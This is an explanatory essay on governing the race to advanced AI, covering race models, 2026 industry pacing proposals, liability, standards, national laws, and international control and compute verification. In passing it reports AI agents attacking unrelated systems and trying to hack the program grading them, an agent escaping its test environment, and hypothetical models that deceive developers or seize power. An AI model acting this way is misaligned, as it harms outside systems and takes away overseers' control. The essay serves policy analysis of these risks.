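Naudé and Dimitri (2020), in *The race for an artificial general intelligence*, modelled the race as a contest in which every entrant pays for its research whether or not it wins, so only the strongest teams take part. In their model, a prize for an intermediate result makes it more likely that some team will reach the final goal, which makes public control more urgent. They recommended that governments tax AI and buy it through public procurement, which lets them set conditions on the technology.

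In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a tax that takes a quarter of the winner's gains has no effect on safety at full enmity, because every other outcome is worth nothing to a team and it still wants the same chance of a safe win. But if that quarter goes to the loser, enmity in effect falls from 1 to 2/3. With two teams and public information, this lowers the risk from 42 to 30 percent. A tax on research itself could work differently, by discouraging some teams from entering.

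| Remedy | What it changes in the race model |
| --- | --- |
| Promise to assist a leading project | Fewer teams |
| Shared upside, low exposure, low advantage | Less enmity, because losing costs less |
| Shared downside | A worse disaster, like a higher C in the moratorium model |
| High trust | No parameter, but it can move teams from a mutual race to a mutual pause |
| Tax on AI | Fewer teams, or less enmity if the losers share the revenue |
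| Intermediate prize | More teams, if it attracts entrants |
| Public procurement with safety conditions | A lower speed cost of safety |

### What became of the promises

OpenAI restated the assist clause in 2023, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. Its new statement of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), did not repeat the clause. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote instead that there would be periods when OpenAI needed to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" before proceeding further. Euronews (2026) reported this as the end of the promise to step aside, although the charter stayed on OpenAI's website with the clause included.

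The new wording is much weaker. It has no trigger, and a company can collaborate with a rival while still trying to beat it. But even the original clause would have been hard to apply in 2026, when several companies had similar models and none was obviously the one to assist.

In September 2026 Amodei proposed a different kind of cooperation. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that companies must slow the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. One reason was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, which had drastically sped up progress since the summer. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm, six months to a year later, might seize control of the whole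 internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

The plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The evaluators are probably the most important part, since monitoring prevents the war of attrition in *Racing to Ruin*.

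Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf (2026) agreed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that commercial incentives cause a race to the bottom, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public, so a slower pace might protect its lead.

On 29 September, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary commitment to internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Internal controls may catch mistakes, but they don't remove a company's fear that rivals will overtake it.

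### The antitrust objection

A company can legally slow down on its own, but an agreement among competitors to do so is riskier because antitrust law restricts deals in which companies jointly limit what they offer customers. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

Plaintiffs in a lawsuit claim that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google coordinated to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). AI companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging". Federal Trade Commission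 chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse.

The suspicion is reasonable, because some of the conditions that make races safer in the models are ones that antitrust law exists to prevent. Fewer teams and weaker competition reduce the danger of the race, but they also tend to raise prices and give the remaining companies more power. One company could join an agreement as a sincere precaution while another joins it to protect its market.

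A broad antitrust exemption may not be necessary. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether existing law already distinguishes genuine, narrow safety cooperation from a cartel, or whether companies need clearer guidance from the agencies. An agreement is easier to defend if it covers only specific dangers, lets outsiders check compliance, and leaves prices and ordinary products alone. A legislature could also set the limits itself, so that companies don't need an agreement. In November Amodei outlined a law that would include speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human control, but he still rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable.

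### Agreed limits on capability

The most specific proposal came from OpenAI that same month. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Jakub Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, and a better model has a lower perplexity. Each laboratory would promise not to go below a given perplexity until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

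On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, adopted the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted laboratories to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

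OpenAI argued that without shared rules, cautious laboratories would fall behind. It had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its test environment, and said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". But as Constantin points out, Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

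If every laboratory kept to the limit, none could gain by skipping precautions to get past it. But the leaders would wait there while the others caught up. In the two-team example with full enmity, a lead of 0.4 gives a 60 percent risk of disaster. If waiting reduced the lead to 0.1 and the agreement then collapsed, the risk would be 90 percent. Such an agreement could therefore leave the world worse off if it held for a while and then failed, unless the laboratories had used the time to make precautions much easier to take.

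Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He offered to collaborate on shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures, which laboratories rarely do. He agreed that the measure is useful for research, partly because it helps predict how strong a model will be. But he saw drawbacks to basing a limit on it, and thought a complete system of pacing would need to make up for them. The measure covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and not the later reinforcement learning that teaches it to write code or solve scientific problems. A laboratory that had reached a limit based on perplexity alone could therefore keep making its models more capable through further reinforcement learning.

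## National regulation, standards and liability

A legislature can impose duties on developers who would not accept them voluntarily. By 2020, researchers and officials had discussed domestic options: certification by a public agency, technical standards, outside scrutiny such as audits, export controls on chips, and broad principles that governments agreed on but could not enforce. Most of these ideas came from industries where accidents are common but limited in scale, such as aviation and consumer products, so it was unclear how well they would work against a catastrophe.

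### Certification backed by liability

Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, proposed an agency that would certify AI systems as safe but could not ban uncertified ones. Liability rules would give companies a reason to seek certification. The makers and sellers of an uncertified system would face strict liability, meaning that they would have to pay for any harm it caused however careful they had been, and a victim could recover the full amount from any one of them. If the system was certified, the victim would have to prove negligence. If every company responsible for a certified system was bankrupt, the agency would pay the victim from a special fund.

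To get a certificate, a developer would hand over its complete source code and test results, and the agency would run its own tests. The criteria might include the risk of physical harm, whether the system's goals match human ones, and whether people can keep control of it. Scherer proposed giving this job to an agency because courts are bad at it. Lawyers choose cases that pay well, which may not involve the most dangerous systems, and they can nearly always find an expert to testify for their side.

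Suppose an AI product has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 billion of damage. Under strict liability, its maker should expect to pay $10 million. If certification made the maker liable only for negligence, and victims could prove negligence 30 percent of the time, that would fall to $3 million. The maker should therefore apply for a certificate if doing so costs less than $7 million.

Scherer saw that AI would be harder to police than a nuclear plant. Programmers can work from anywhere, build on code written by strangers in other countries, and produce a system whose flaws outsiders cannot see. Lawsuits pose little threat to a hobbyist with no money or a foreign laboratory that no local court can reach. This worry is partly out of date, since training a leading model now takes an enormous data centre, but it still applies to people who download and modify a finished model. The certificates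 were also meant for products offered for sale, so they would give little warning about a system that a laboratory kept for its own use.

The scheme suits harms such as car crashes and bad medical advice. Scherer conceded that if AI poses a catastrophic risk, something like drug approval might be necessary, in which nothing can be sold until the agency approves it.

### Why liability fails for catastrophes

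Liability makes companies careful by making them pay for the harm they cause, but a company cannot pay more than it has. Lawyers call a defendant that cannot pay what it owes "judgment-proof". *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines whether the leading AI companies could pay about $20 billion, roughly the most that insurers could feasibly cover.

Suppose a developer has $20 billion in assets and insurance, and its system has a one in a thousand chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer's expected payment is only $20 million, or 0.2 percent of that. A developer that cared only about money would refuse to spend $25 million on a precaution that eliminated the danger. Scherer's incentive shrinks by the same proportion, because certification would be worth $14 million to this developer, compared with $7 billion if it could pay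 in full.

No fund could cover the damages in the worst cases. If a court valued each life at only $1 million, damages for the death of 15 percent of humanity, Bostrom's threshold for devastation, would be about thirteen times the world's 2019 output. After an extinction there would be no plaintiffs, courts or insurers. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) points out that governments are also judgment-proof against such risks, meaning that they could not pay the damages either.

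There are three proposals to fix this. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil would have courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a huge one. If such near misses were 100 times as likely as the $10 trillion catastrophe, the developer would have to pay an extra $100 billion for each one, which it could not do either. With $20 billion available for damages, the method works fully only if near misses are at least 500 times as likely as the catastrophe. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* adds that the damages might be unconstitutional in the United States, that suitable near misses may be hard to find, and that the signal to developers would be very noisy.

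*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes copying the liability rules for nuclear power. The developer alone would be liable for a major accident, whether or not it was at fault, but only up to a cap. Because bankruptcy already limits what a company pays, a cap may do little to make developers more careless. A known maximum also makes it possible for insurers to offer cover. The state could also act as insurer of last resort, as it does for terrorism and nuclear accidents.

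Insurers have a reason to inspect the companies they cover, so insurance could make moderately large disasters less likely. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that this should also reduce the risk of extinction, to the extent that the two risks are correlated. The correlation is probably strong when the cause is carelessness, because a laboratory that monitors its models badly will have small accidents as well as a higher chance of a catastrophe. But a model that behaved well until it was able to seize power would produce no earlier claims for an insurer to learn from, so its developer's premiums might stay low until then.

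### Technical standards

A standard is an agreed description of how to make a product or run a process. Cihon (2019) argued in *Standards for AI Governance* that existing standards bodies could spread safe practices around the world more easily than a new treaty could. The two bodies most active on AI were the IEEE, an engineers' association, and a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

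Some standards need no enforcement. Makers of Wi-Fi equipment all follow the same protocol because they want their products to connect to everyone else's. But each factory would gain by ignoring a pollution standard, so somebody has to check compliance and reward it. This can work even though ISO standards are nominally voluntary. By 2017, organizations in 171 countries held over 360,000 certificates for ISO's environmental management standard, even though certification can cost more than $100,000 per site. Cihon also notes that the standard has clearly not solved the larger environmental problems.

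Several pressures turn a voluntary standard into something close to an obligation:

- World Trade Organization rules tell members to base their product regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist
- governments require standards in the contracts they award, as the American defence department does for software
- multinational companies impose them on suppliers, and often follow the strictest large market everywhere to keep their costs down

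A company that has to obey a strict rule at home has a reason to want its foreign competitors to obey it too. After the United States restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer, DuPont lobbied for a worldwide ban.

These pressures all depend on purchases, so they hardly reach basic research. The trade rules cover products and the processes used to make them, and they allow exceptions for urgent safety or security problems. A customer can ask whether a chatbot meets a standard but has no reason to ask how a laboratory ran an experiment two years earlier. Cihon found no precedent for a standard governing fundamental research, and thought one on safety was unlikely to appear unless AI researchers pushed for it. Four research centres, FHI, FLI, CLTC and CFI, similarly warned NIST, the American standards agency, that market demand would not reflect the full need for standards on safety research.

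In 2019 the leading AI laboratories were largely absent from the standards committees, which were working on terminology, privacy, bias and similar matters. One IEEE project, on designing systems that fail safely, was more relevant to catastrophic risk. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) still repeated Cihon's 2019 description of the field.

### Audits, incident reports and rewards for finding flaws

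A standard achieves little if nobody can tell who follows it. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) looked for ways to let outsiders check developers' claims about their systems. They compared AI with air travel, where passengers rely on inspections and laws instead of a manufacturer's advertising. If developers could check their rivals' precautions, they would also be under less pressure to cut corners in a race.

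An outside auditor could see confidential code and data, test the developer's claims, and publish a verdict without revealing the secrets. Brundage and colleagues admit that nobody had yet worked out good methods for auditing AI, or who should pay. As one answer to the question of payment, Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose a "regulatory market" in which governments require developers to buy oversight from private regulators. The government sets the goals, and the private firms compete to find the best way to meet them. Developers may choose the most lenient firm, so the government would have to inspect the private regulators.

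Software companies pay outsiders who report security flaws. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar bounties for finding bias and unsafe behaviour in AI. Bounties bring in people the company would not have hired. However, they work less well when a flaw has no ready fix, and a badly designed scheme can reward the wrong work.

Sharing incident reports is a collective action problem because everyone can learn from an accident, but only the developer that admits to it gets the bad publicity. Brundage and colleagues therefore want a neutral body to collect reports in confidence and remove the names. They define an incident broadly, as unexpected or undesired behaviour that causes harm or could have done so. This definition includes near misses, which matter for catastrophic risk because they are the closest available substitute for data on disasters that have never happened.

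All of these measures were voluntary, so a reckless developer could ignore them. And while an auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, no test can yet prove that a very capable model is safe.

### Export controls and the OECD principles

Export controls restrict what a country's companies may sell abroad. A 2018 US law required the government to identify "emerging and foundational" technologies that needed controls, and the Commerce Department soon listed AI as a candidate. Software was a poor target for the same reason that controls on encryption had failed in the 1990s. Carrick Flynn's *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (2020) advised against new controls on general-purpose AI software and favoured controls on the equipment for making advanced chips. That equipment is huge, extremely complicated and made in only a few countries, and only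 one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. In October 2022, the United States adopted broad controls on advanced chips and chip-making tools for China.

Controls on hardware affect who can train a leading model and how soon, but they do not make anyone train it more carefully. A determined buyer can get around them by using smugglers, renting computers in a third country, or combining weaker chips with better algorithms. Controls also give a targeted government a strong reason to build its own chip industry.

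The effect of controls on catastrophic risk depends on how they change the race. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the risk of disaster is 60 percent. If controls lengthened the lead to 0.3 and changed nothing else, the risk would fall to 40 percent. But if they also raised enmity to 1, the risk would rise to 70 percent. In this model, controls reduce the risk only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than the enmity. Even then, the leader has to spend its extra time on safety.

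The mildest option was a statement of principles. In May 2019, the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and several other governments endorsed the Principles on Artificial Intelligence, which *AI & Global Governance* (2019), also by Cihon, calls the first international agreement of its kind. Under them, AI should benefit people, respect human rights and democratic values, be transparent, work safely, and have somebody accountable for it. Governments and companies face no penalty for ignoring the principles, which were written for ordinary uses of AI, although the safety principle is general enough to cover a catastrophe.

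They still had some effect on binding law through their vocabulary. California's 2025 statute defines an AI model in words very close to the OECD's revised definition of an AI system, and so does the European Union's AI Act. Scherer had expected defining AI to be one of a regulator's hardest problems.

### Whether to regulate before advanced AI exists

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that applies to all these options. While a technology is new, governments could change its course easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and customers depend on it, and changing course is slow and expensive.

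An early rule can become too broad as training costs fall. If a 2019 law had required a licence to train even the smallest version of GPT-2, by 2024 it would have applied to hobbyists spending $20. Late rules are just as easy to criticize. Scherer observed that courts may take years to settle who is liable for a new technology, and that progress in AI might speed up in the meantime.

Those who wanted to wait gave several reasons. An expert panel convened by Stanford University concluded in 2016 that regulating AI in general would be a mistake, because AI is not one thing and its risks differ by use. In January 2020 the White House published draft guidance telling agencies to avoid rules that needlessly held back innovation. Even some people worried about extreme risks thought governments knew too little to act. In a set of notes titled *Concrete actionable policies relevant to AI safety (written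 2019)*, the British policy professional weeatquince (2022) says that without more agreement among experts it was unclear whether a government should recognize the risk from transformative AI at all.

The argument for waiting depends on the first serious harm being small enough to learn from. That is a reasonable assumption for biased hiring software, but much less so for a system that could escape human control.

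A middle course was to build the ability to regulate before writing detailed rules. weeatquince took ideas from nuclear safety, including an independent regulator staffed by technical experts with very broad goals, and a shared record of AI systems behaving unexpectedly. Britain's official register of risks covered only the next five years, and the notes suggest looking at least twenty years ahead. By 2022 weeatquince had come to doubt several of the other proposals, such as government funding for AI safety research, which might end up making AI more powerful. The middle course was probably the best advice available in 2019, since an expert regulator would have been useful whichever dangers turned out to be real.

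### What legislatures enacted

Binding rules for the most powerful models arrived in the mid-2020s. The European Union chose them over guidelines, as Smuha explains in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, and its AI Act entered into force in August 2024. In the United States, Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes that Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws but failed to pass one, so states legislated first. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes California's SB 53 as a milder successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Newsom objected that it singled out large, expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

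| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Models covered | Strictest duties above 10<sup>25</sup> training operations | Above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Above 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
| Developers covered | Any size | Main duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Main duties above $500 million in yearly revenue |
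| Deadline for reporting incidents | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The European law gives regulators the most power. Under Article 55, developers of models above the threshold must test them, reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Articles 91 to 93 let the European Commission demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. These powers resemble those of a drug regulator, except that developers do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

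SB 53 explicitly addresses the risk of catastrophe, meaning a single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, by helping to make weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes without human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a large developer must publish a framework for managing these risks and comply with it. This makes a voluntary promise enforceable, much as Brundage and colleagues wanted. But the developer writes the framework and may weaken it later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

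The state fines are small. BillTrack50 (2025) gives California's maximum as $1 million, which a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue earns in about 26 minutes. The European maximum for the same company would be $600 million. New York's legislature passed fines of $10 million and $30 million, but AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* reports that 2026 amendments reduced them to $1 million and $3 million.

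Those amendments also brought the New York law closer to California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats parts of California's statement of intent almost word for word, so rules can spread by imitation as well as through the trade pressures that Cihon described. However, New York added an office within its financial regulator to administer the law, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California in Regulating Development of Frontier AI Models*. Pozza, Scott and White point out that New York's separate deadline for reporting incidents conflicts with the Trump administration's wish for a single federal law.

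Lawmakers took up incident reporting more widely than any other idea from around 2019, though in a narrower form than Brundage and colleagues proposed. In California, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death or injury. A loss of control must normally also cause death or injury to count, unless the model deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. Many near misses therefore go unreported. The state protects employees who raise concerns, and from 2027 it will publish anonymized yearly summaries of the reports.

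Standards and audits advanced more slowly. California requires developers to explain how they use recognized standards and outside assessors, but it sets no standard itself and requires no audits. Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require audits of large developers from 2028.

None of these laws adopted Scherer's central idea of offering lighter liability in return for certification, none set up a compensation fund, and bounties remain voluntary. The EU requires makers of certain high-risk products to show that they meet its rules before selling them, but the requirement mostly concerns everyday harm. A separate EU directive extends strict liability to software from 9 December 2026, but has the same weakness against catastrophes as any other liability rule.

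Lawmakers tried to ease Collingridge's dilemma by making the rules easier to update. California's technology department must review the definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes. The state's threshold also counts computing power used after the first stage of training, including for reinforcement learning, which a limit based on perplexity would miss. Any fixed threshold will still become outdated, because better algorithms let developers build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

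The laws differ most on how they treat models inside a laboratory before release, where Cihon had expected standards to fail. California requires large developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. Article 2 of the European law exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. If that exemption covers a test in which an AI agent escapes and hacks other systems, the Commission could not act under the Act against a model that escaped before its release, although it could withdraw a model already on sale.

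## International agreements and central control of advanced AI

One country can fine a careless AI laboratory or withdraw its model from sale, but laboratories elsewhere can carry on as before, and the whole world shares the risk. By about 2020, researchers had proposed five kinds of international remedy, which differ mainly in how much power governments would have to give up.

- **A forum** lets governments discuss AI and agree on norms. Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, first proposed in 2018 an international AI organization that would begin this way, with standards that bind nobody.
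- **An inspectorate** checks what countries actually do. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors compare a country's nuclear material with what its government has declared. The agency cannot punish a violation itself, so it reports it to the UN Security Council.
- **A joint research project** brings several governments together to pay for one laboratory, as European countries do at CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva.
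- **A treaty to limit or halt development** commits governments not to build, or let anyone else build, AI beyond some limit.
- **A singleton**, in which one agency has the final say over the whole world, could come from an agreement between countries, but one state or project could also get so far ahead that it could stop everyone else from building a rival system.

Some of these options work only in combination. A treaty to halt development needs inspectors, for instance, and a joint project does little about a race unless its members also agree to close or limit their own projects. The comparison with CERN is misleading in one respect, because CERN's founding convention requires it to publish its results, while a joint project on dangerous AI would have to keep many of its results secret.

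### The case for and against a central institution

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, asked whether to put a set of AI issues under one organization. They looked at how international institutions had performed in trade, the environment and other fields. In 2019 many bodies were already working on some aspect of AI, including UN agencies, the OECD and committees on road traffic and shipping.

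One argument for centralizing AI governance in a single institution is that it can have more power. The World Trade Organization is so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. Environmental policy has no equivalent institution, and its treaties can work against other environmental goals. The 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer encouraged companies to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which turned out to be potent greenhouse gases, and governments took almost three decades to correct this. Taking part in a single institution also requires less money and fewer people. Poor countries and charities cannot send people to every meeting, and machine-learning experts are too scarce for each organization to have its own.

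The main argument against international control of advanced AI is that large institutions are slow to set up. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree on a 26 percent cut in tariffs. In the trade talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38 percent cut. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. If an AI treaty took as long as Kyoto, and negotiations had begun when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, it would take effect in 2027.

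A central institution can also fail all at once, and its failure may discredit better proposals. Cihon and colleagues point out that it gives lobbyists a single target, but add that powerful companies and states can also dominate a system of many separate institutions, because only they have the resources to attend all the meetings.

Any agreement involves a compromise between how many countries join and how much it requires of them. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement removed most of its legal obligations so that the American president could join without Senate approval, but the United States later withdrew. The countries that lead in AI are also among those most reluctant to accept limits on their weapons.

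This compromise may be easier for advanced AI than for the climate, because far fewer countries matter. Pilz and colleagues estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers they could identify, and China about 15 percent. If both countries were willing, an agreement between them could therefore be strict and still cover most of the danger.

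Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed institution with a manageable task could be beneficial, but a badly designed one might be worse than none. They expected the fragmented system to last for the time being and recommended monitoring whether its parts contradicted one another, worked together, and filled gaps without central direction. At the time, no clear international law covered AI-enabled cyberwarfare or machines that could outperform people at every task. Their advice was sensible in 2020, but it assumes there will be time to set up an institution after monitoring shows a need for one.

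### The Baruch Plan

The closest precedent for central control of a dangerous technology is an American proposal of 1946. It began as a report by a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and a panel led by David Lilienthal, with many of the ideas supplied by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The panel doubted that inspectors could catch a country that ran its own uranium plants for peaceful purposes and secretly diverted some of the material. It therefore proposed an international authority that would own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants. Enrichment by anyone else would break the rules, so inspectors would not have to determine its purpose.

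The authority would spread its plants among many countries. A government that seized the plants on its territory would still need perhaps a year to make bombs, which would give other countries time to respond. Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that the scheme relied on openness and cooperation with the Soviet Union rather than immediate punishment.

Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman chose to present the plan, added penalties for violations and insisted that no country could veto them. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). The United States would give up its bombs only once the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban and destroy all atomic weapons and then discuss controls. In December the commission approved the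 American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and the much weaker IAEA was founded in 1957.

Two disagreements were particularly hard to resolve. One was over which side should act first, since that side would be exposed if the other then refused to follow. The second was over whether penalties could be vetoed. The Soviet government expected to be outvoted in any international authority, so it saw penalties without a veto as something the United States could use against it. Better drafting might not have helped, since Stalin had already ordered an all-out effort in August 1945 to build a bomb.

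*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) draws lessons for other technologies from efforts to control nuclear weapons between 1944 and 1951. It found that radical schemes for international control can win broad support when a technology threatens everyone's existence, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical". It also found that technical experts need political skill to be useful, that governments are more likely to muddle through than to follow a grand strategy, and that secrecy can do harm. One harm was overconfidence. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years to catch up, but it took four.

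Radical proposals became official policy in 1946 partly because people had seen what happened to Hiroshima. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* warns that future technologies may not cause such visible harm before governments have to decide how to control them.

Writers on AI disagree about what to learn from the plan's failure. The campaign group ControlAI, in *Cold War to Code War*, attributes it to countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty, and wants AI agreements designed to make giving it up politically easier. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be much more feasible than a monopoly. The later history of nuclear weapons partly supports this. Inspections, export controls and test bans did not eliminate nuclear weapons, but only nine countries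 have them today. However, partial measures are good enough only if the world can survive a few failures.

### What an inspector could count

Arms negotiators tend to limit what they can verify. In their first strategic arms agreement, in 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile launchers instead of warheads, partly because they could use satellites to count silos and submarines but not the warheads inside a missile.

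Inspectors could verify an AI agreement by monitoring data centres, much as they verify nuclear arms treaties by monitoring missile silos. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons to focus on computing power: large collections of chips are detectable, suppliers can refuse to sell to particular buyers, chips are easy to count, and only a few companies can make the best ones. AI also depends on algorithms, data and skilled people, but anyone can copy an algorithm in seconds, and satellites can't detect it.

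The next table shows what an inspector would look for. It assumes chips like Nvidia's H100 of 2022, which can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, running at 40 percent of that speed for 100 days. Each chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment.

| Operations in the training run | Chips needed | Electricity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 290 | 0.4 megawatts |
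| 10<sup>25</sup> | 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
| 10<sup>26</sup> (the threshold in California and New York) | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| 10<sup>27</sup> | 290,000 | 400 megawatts |

A 400-megawatt site is impossible to hide because it needs its own substation and an enormous cooling system. But 290 chips fit into fewer than forty servers, which could stand in the basement of an office building. Newer chips are faster, so a developer would need fewer of them.

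Inspectors can detect that chips are missing by checking a random sample. Suppose a country has registered a million chips and secretly moved 29,000 of them to another site. If inspectors ask to see 100 chips, chosen at random by serial number, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.971<sup>100</sup>, or about 95 percent. If the country moved only 290 chips, inspectors would have to check more than 10,000 to have the same chance. Enforcing a limit a hundred times lower therefore requires about a hundred times as many checks.

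This method works only for registered chips, so inspectors must also track chips from the factory. If factories made five million chips a year and 1 percent disappeared on the way to customers, the missing 50,000 could complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about two months. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with large plants. If a plant separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year and its operators measure it to within 1 percent, they could lose track of 80 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs by the IAEA's estimate.

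Inspectors who have found a developer's chips still need to know how they are being used, because the same chips can be used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to tell these uses apart. Each chip would occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the model weights it was working on. The developer would give inspectors a record of its training runs, including the data and code. The inspectors would then repeat a small part of the training and check whether the result matched the fingerprint. This would require recording software that the chips' owners could not tamper with, and a way for inspectors to do the check without learning the developer's secrets. Military users would be especially unwilling to accept such inspections.

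Other things are easier to hide. A spy can steal a finished model on a disk. A developer can divide some kinds of training among many small sites, and can improve a model after its first training by methods that look much like ordinary use. Better algorithms are the most serious problem in the long run. If they cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two thirds each year, a model that takes 29,000 chips now would take about 360 in four years. A limit on computing power would then have to fall continually, or the agreement would also have to restrict research into better algorithms, which would require inspectors to monitor people as well as machines.

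### Holdouts and abuse of power

Any international plan for controlling advanced AI has to deal with the possibility that a country will refuse to join and develop the technology alone. It also has to prevent the people who run the institution from abusing their power. Measures to deal with a country that refuses to join tend to increase the risk of such abuse.

| Design | A country that proceeds alone | Abuse by the institution |
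| --- | --- | --- |
| Forum | Faces nothing worse than criticism | Little power to abuse |
| Inspectorate | Other countries get a warning but must act on it themselves | Spying, or accusing only some offenders |
| Joint project | Faces a stronger competitor, or steals its work | The host country or the managers could seize the AI |
| Treaty to halt | Gains ground while the members wait | Leading members could exempt themselves |
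| Singleton | Cannot proceed, if the singleton is strong enough | Nobody outside can correct it, perhaps ever |

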